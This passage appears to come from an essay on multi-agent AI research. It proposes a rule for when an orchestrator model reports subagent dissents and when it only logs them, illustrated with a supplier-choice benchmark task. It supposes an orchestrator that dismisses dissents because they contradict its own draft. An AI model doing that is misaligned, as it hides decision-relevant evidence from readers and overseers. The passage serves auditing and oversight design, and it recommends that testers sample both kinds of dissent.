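These objections suggest a rule. An orchestrator should report a dissent in its answer if all of the following are true, and otherwise keep it in a record that the reader can open:

- The dissent would change the reader's decision or justify a further check.
- It has evidence of its own.
- The orchestrator cannot settle it cheaply before answering.

As the calculation of a check's value showed, a dissent can justify a check even when it is probably wrong. Some of the dissents reported under the rule will therefore be mistaken, as the Air Force's missile footnotes of 1961 were.

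Pointing out a specific gap in the majority's evidence has to count as "evidence of its own". Otherwise the rule would have excluded the Army and Navy's more accurate dissent from the same year. A second subagent repeating the same press release adds no evidence, and neither does a general remark that records may be incomplete.

The table applies the rule to the factory and to the supplier task from *DRNoise*, assuming that four subagents name Brindle based on the records and a fifth names Orison based on the trade review.

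| Condition | The 1991 soil survey | The trade review |
|---|---|---|
| Would it change the decision or justify a check? | Yes, the buyer could drill before signing | Yes, the reader might choose another supplier |
| Does it have evidence of its own? | Yes, a solvent reading from a particular borehole | No, only an unsupported statement |
| Can the orchestrator settle it cheaply? | No, that would take a new borehole or a missing disposal record | Yes, by opening the certificate and delivery records |
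| Result | Report it in the answer | Keep it in the record |

Small changes in the facts would reverse both results. If the orchestrator found a certificate showing that a contractor had removed the soil beside the paint shop and that later samples were clean, the survey would belong in the record. If one of Brindle's delivery records were missing, the orchestrator could not confirm that all three shipments arrived on time. It should report that gap, which weakens the majority's case whether or not the trade review is reliable.

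The record should contain enough for someone to reopen the question. If the delivery records showed that one of Orison's shipments was late, the entry might read:

> One subagent gave Orison Fabrication as its answer, citing a trade review that contains no delivery data. I did not adopt this answer because Orison's own delivery records show a late shipment in March.

The orchestrator applies this rule to its own answer, so it can misuse the rule. It might call a dissent trivial because the dissent contradicts its draft, or it might settle a dispute wrongly. Even when it had every record, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer in 8 of the 100 *DRNoise* tasks. Testers should therefore sample both the dissents the orchestrator printed and those it left in the record, and check whether each one belonged there.
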